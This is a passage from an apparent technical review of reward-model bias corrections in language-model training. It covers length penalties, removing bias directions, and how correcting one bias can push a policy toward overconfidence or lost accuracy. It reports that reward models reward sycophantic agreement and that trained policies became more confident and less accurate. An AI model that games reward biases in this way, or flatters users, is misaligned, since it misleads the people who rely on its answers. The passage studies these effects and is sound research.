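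The researchers also tested the length correction by having each reward model choose the best of 64 answers. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the corrected choices beat the originals in length-adjusted comparisons for four of the five reward models. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose corrected choices won 46.2% of the time. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. No one trained a policy against the corrected models, so it is unknown how much the correction reduces drift.

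### Biases the method doesn't reach

Removing the direction for agreement with the user made reward models less likely to agree with users who were right. On maths problems that AllenAI-Llama-8B had originally got wrong, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 96.3% of the time before the removal and 27.6% after. The share of wrong suggestions it followed also rose, from 75.6% to 88.7%.

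Fein and colleagues conclude that removing a single direction can't correct the preference for particular models' styles either. They don't report trying this, and their supporting evidence is weak. They trained a simple classifier to detect each bias from $\mathbf{h}$, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For four of the five reward models, the second classifier was barely better than chance at detecting style. It often detected length more easily, although they consider length correctable. $\mathbf{h}$ could still contain a more complex style signal that such a classifier would miss.

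A bias toward archaic English might be easy to remove if the reward model responds mainly to a few words and constructions, much as it does to hedges. A general preference for literary prose could be harder to separate from a preference for good writing.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, studied what happens when a policy trains on a corrected reward. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B for 600 steps, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They repeated each setting with four random seeds. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA asks for short factual answers:

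| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became less accurate and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither the loss of accuracy nor the rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias pushes the policy towards another feature without improving true quality. Reward models already give hedging lower scores, and a length penalty discourages it further because hedging takes extra words.

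That explanation accounts for only part of the result. The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from lower accuracy. Shorter answers may have left out reasoning that helped the policy reach the right answer. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The experiment is strong evidence that a length penalty can do unexpected harm, but weaker evidence that the harm came from higher stated confidence.

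A correction can also fail on the bias it targets. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that fits a curve relating reward to length across many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. In that comparison, the link with length became stronger in three of the four newer reward models, which now favoured shorter answers.

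The total covariance between reward $r$ and length $\ell$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell) = \mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell\,|\,x)] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[r|x],\,\mathbb{E}[\ell|x]\big).$$

The first part comes from differences between answers to the same prompt $x$, and the second from differences between prompts. If prompts that call for long answers tend to score highly, the second part is positive. Bringing the total to zero then makes the first part negative, so the scorer gives higher scores to shorter answers to each prompt. On maths problems, the corrected scorers gave higher scores to longer answers instead, perhaps because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores.

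The practical effects were small and mixed. Best-of-N choices on AlpacaEval got worse for two of the five reward models and better for two. On the maths problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### Why fixed test data can't certify a correction

Developers usually test a corrected scorer on a fixed collection of texts, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. This test can show that the scorer no longer rewards length in those texts, but the scorer's effect on a policy also depends on what the policy tends to write.

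A simplified version of their argument uses a score that adds up length, confidence and true quality, with a weight of 0.5 on length. Suppose all three follow normal distributions with a variance of 1 in the reference policy's answers. Under the ideal policy, the average of each feature shifts by its covariance with the score, divided by $\beta$. Removing length from the score therefore changes the average of any other feature $k$ by

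$$-\frac{0.5\,\rho_k}{\beta},$$

where $\rho_k$ is that feature's correlation with length in the reference policy's answers.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and longer answers are less confident (−0.4) but better (0.3). The correction raises confidence by 0.2 and lowers quality by 0.15. With another reference policy, whose longer answers are worse (−0.3), the same correction raises quality by 0.15. A test on fixed texts gives the same result in both cases, because the correction sets the weight on length to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

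Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same scorer, correction and test data can lead to four different outcomes, depending on the reference policy. The correction may simply work, work but shift another bias, replace one bias with another, or lower quality without shifting another bias. Knowing the true quality of every test text wouldn't help predict which outcome will occur, because it doesn't show which texts the trained policy will write.

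They also prove that a developer who measures true quality and every relevant bias can tell these outcomes apart by comparing the policies' own outputs with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, but measuring all of these things is hard. They acknowledge that the comparison can't rule out a shift in a feature that nobody measured.

For practical tests, they recommend using best-of-N or a short training run with at least two reference policies from different families, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should also report the spread of the scores, because halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore appear to reduce drift just by weakening training, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards,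 as GRPO usually does.

None of the 30 works in the review reported enough to confirm that a correction had removed a bias without causing another problem. The corrections may still have succeeded. Twelve works reported better outputs from the policy but didn't track enough other features to rule out a new problem. A developer who removes a bonus for archaic English should also check whether the policy has switched to stiff modern formality, such as "commence" for "start".

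### When to leave a style alone

A correction that ignores context can remove a style even where people prefer it. Bu and colleagues found that two methods of suppressing length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer. They instead trained a reward model to learn how much length should count for each prompt. GPT-4o preferred answers from the policy trained with this reward model in 37% of comparisons, and answers from the policy trained with the uncorrected one in 28%. The first policy's answers were also shorter.

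Register needs the same treatment. A fixed penalty of 0.02 on archaic wording would leave the scorer neutral between plain and archaic translations of a medieval chronicle, even though the archaic one may be better. A scorer that compares the translation's register with the source's could reward archaic English for the chronicle and plain English for a manual. The developer could check this with minimal pairs from both kinds of text.

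Original fiction has no source text to match, so whether to remove the style depends on what users want. Some people ask a chatbot for ornate prose and would consider a plain story a failure. Removing the style from a literary writing tool would make it worse for users who chose it for that style. The case for removing it is stronger when the style appears in emails and instructions, or persists after a user has asked for plain English.

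Whether to correct a bias also depends on the size of the drift. If the bias raises the share of archaic translations only from 2% to 3%, a correction that lowers accuracy by a percentage point is probably not worth making.
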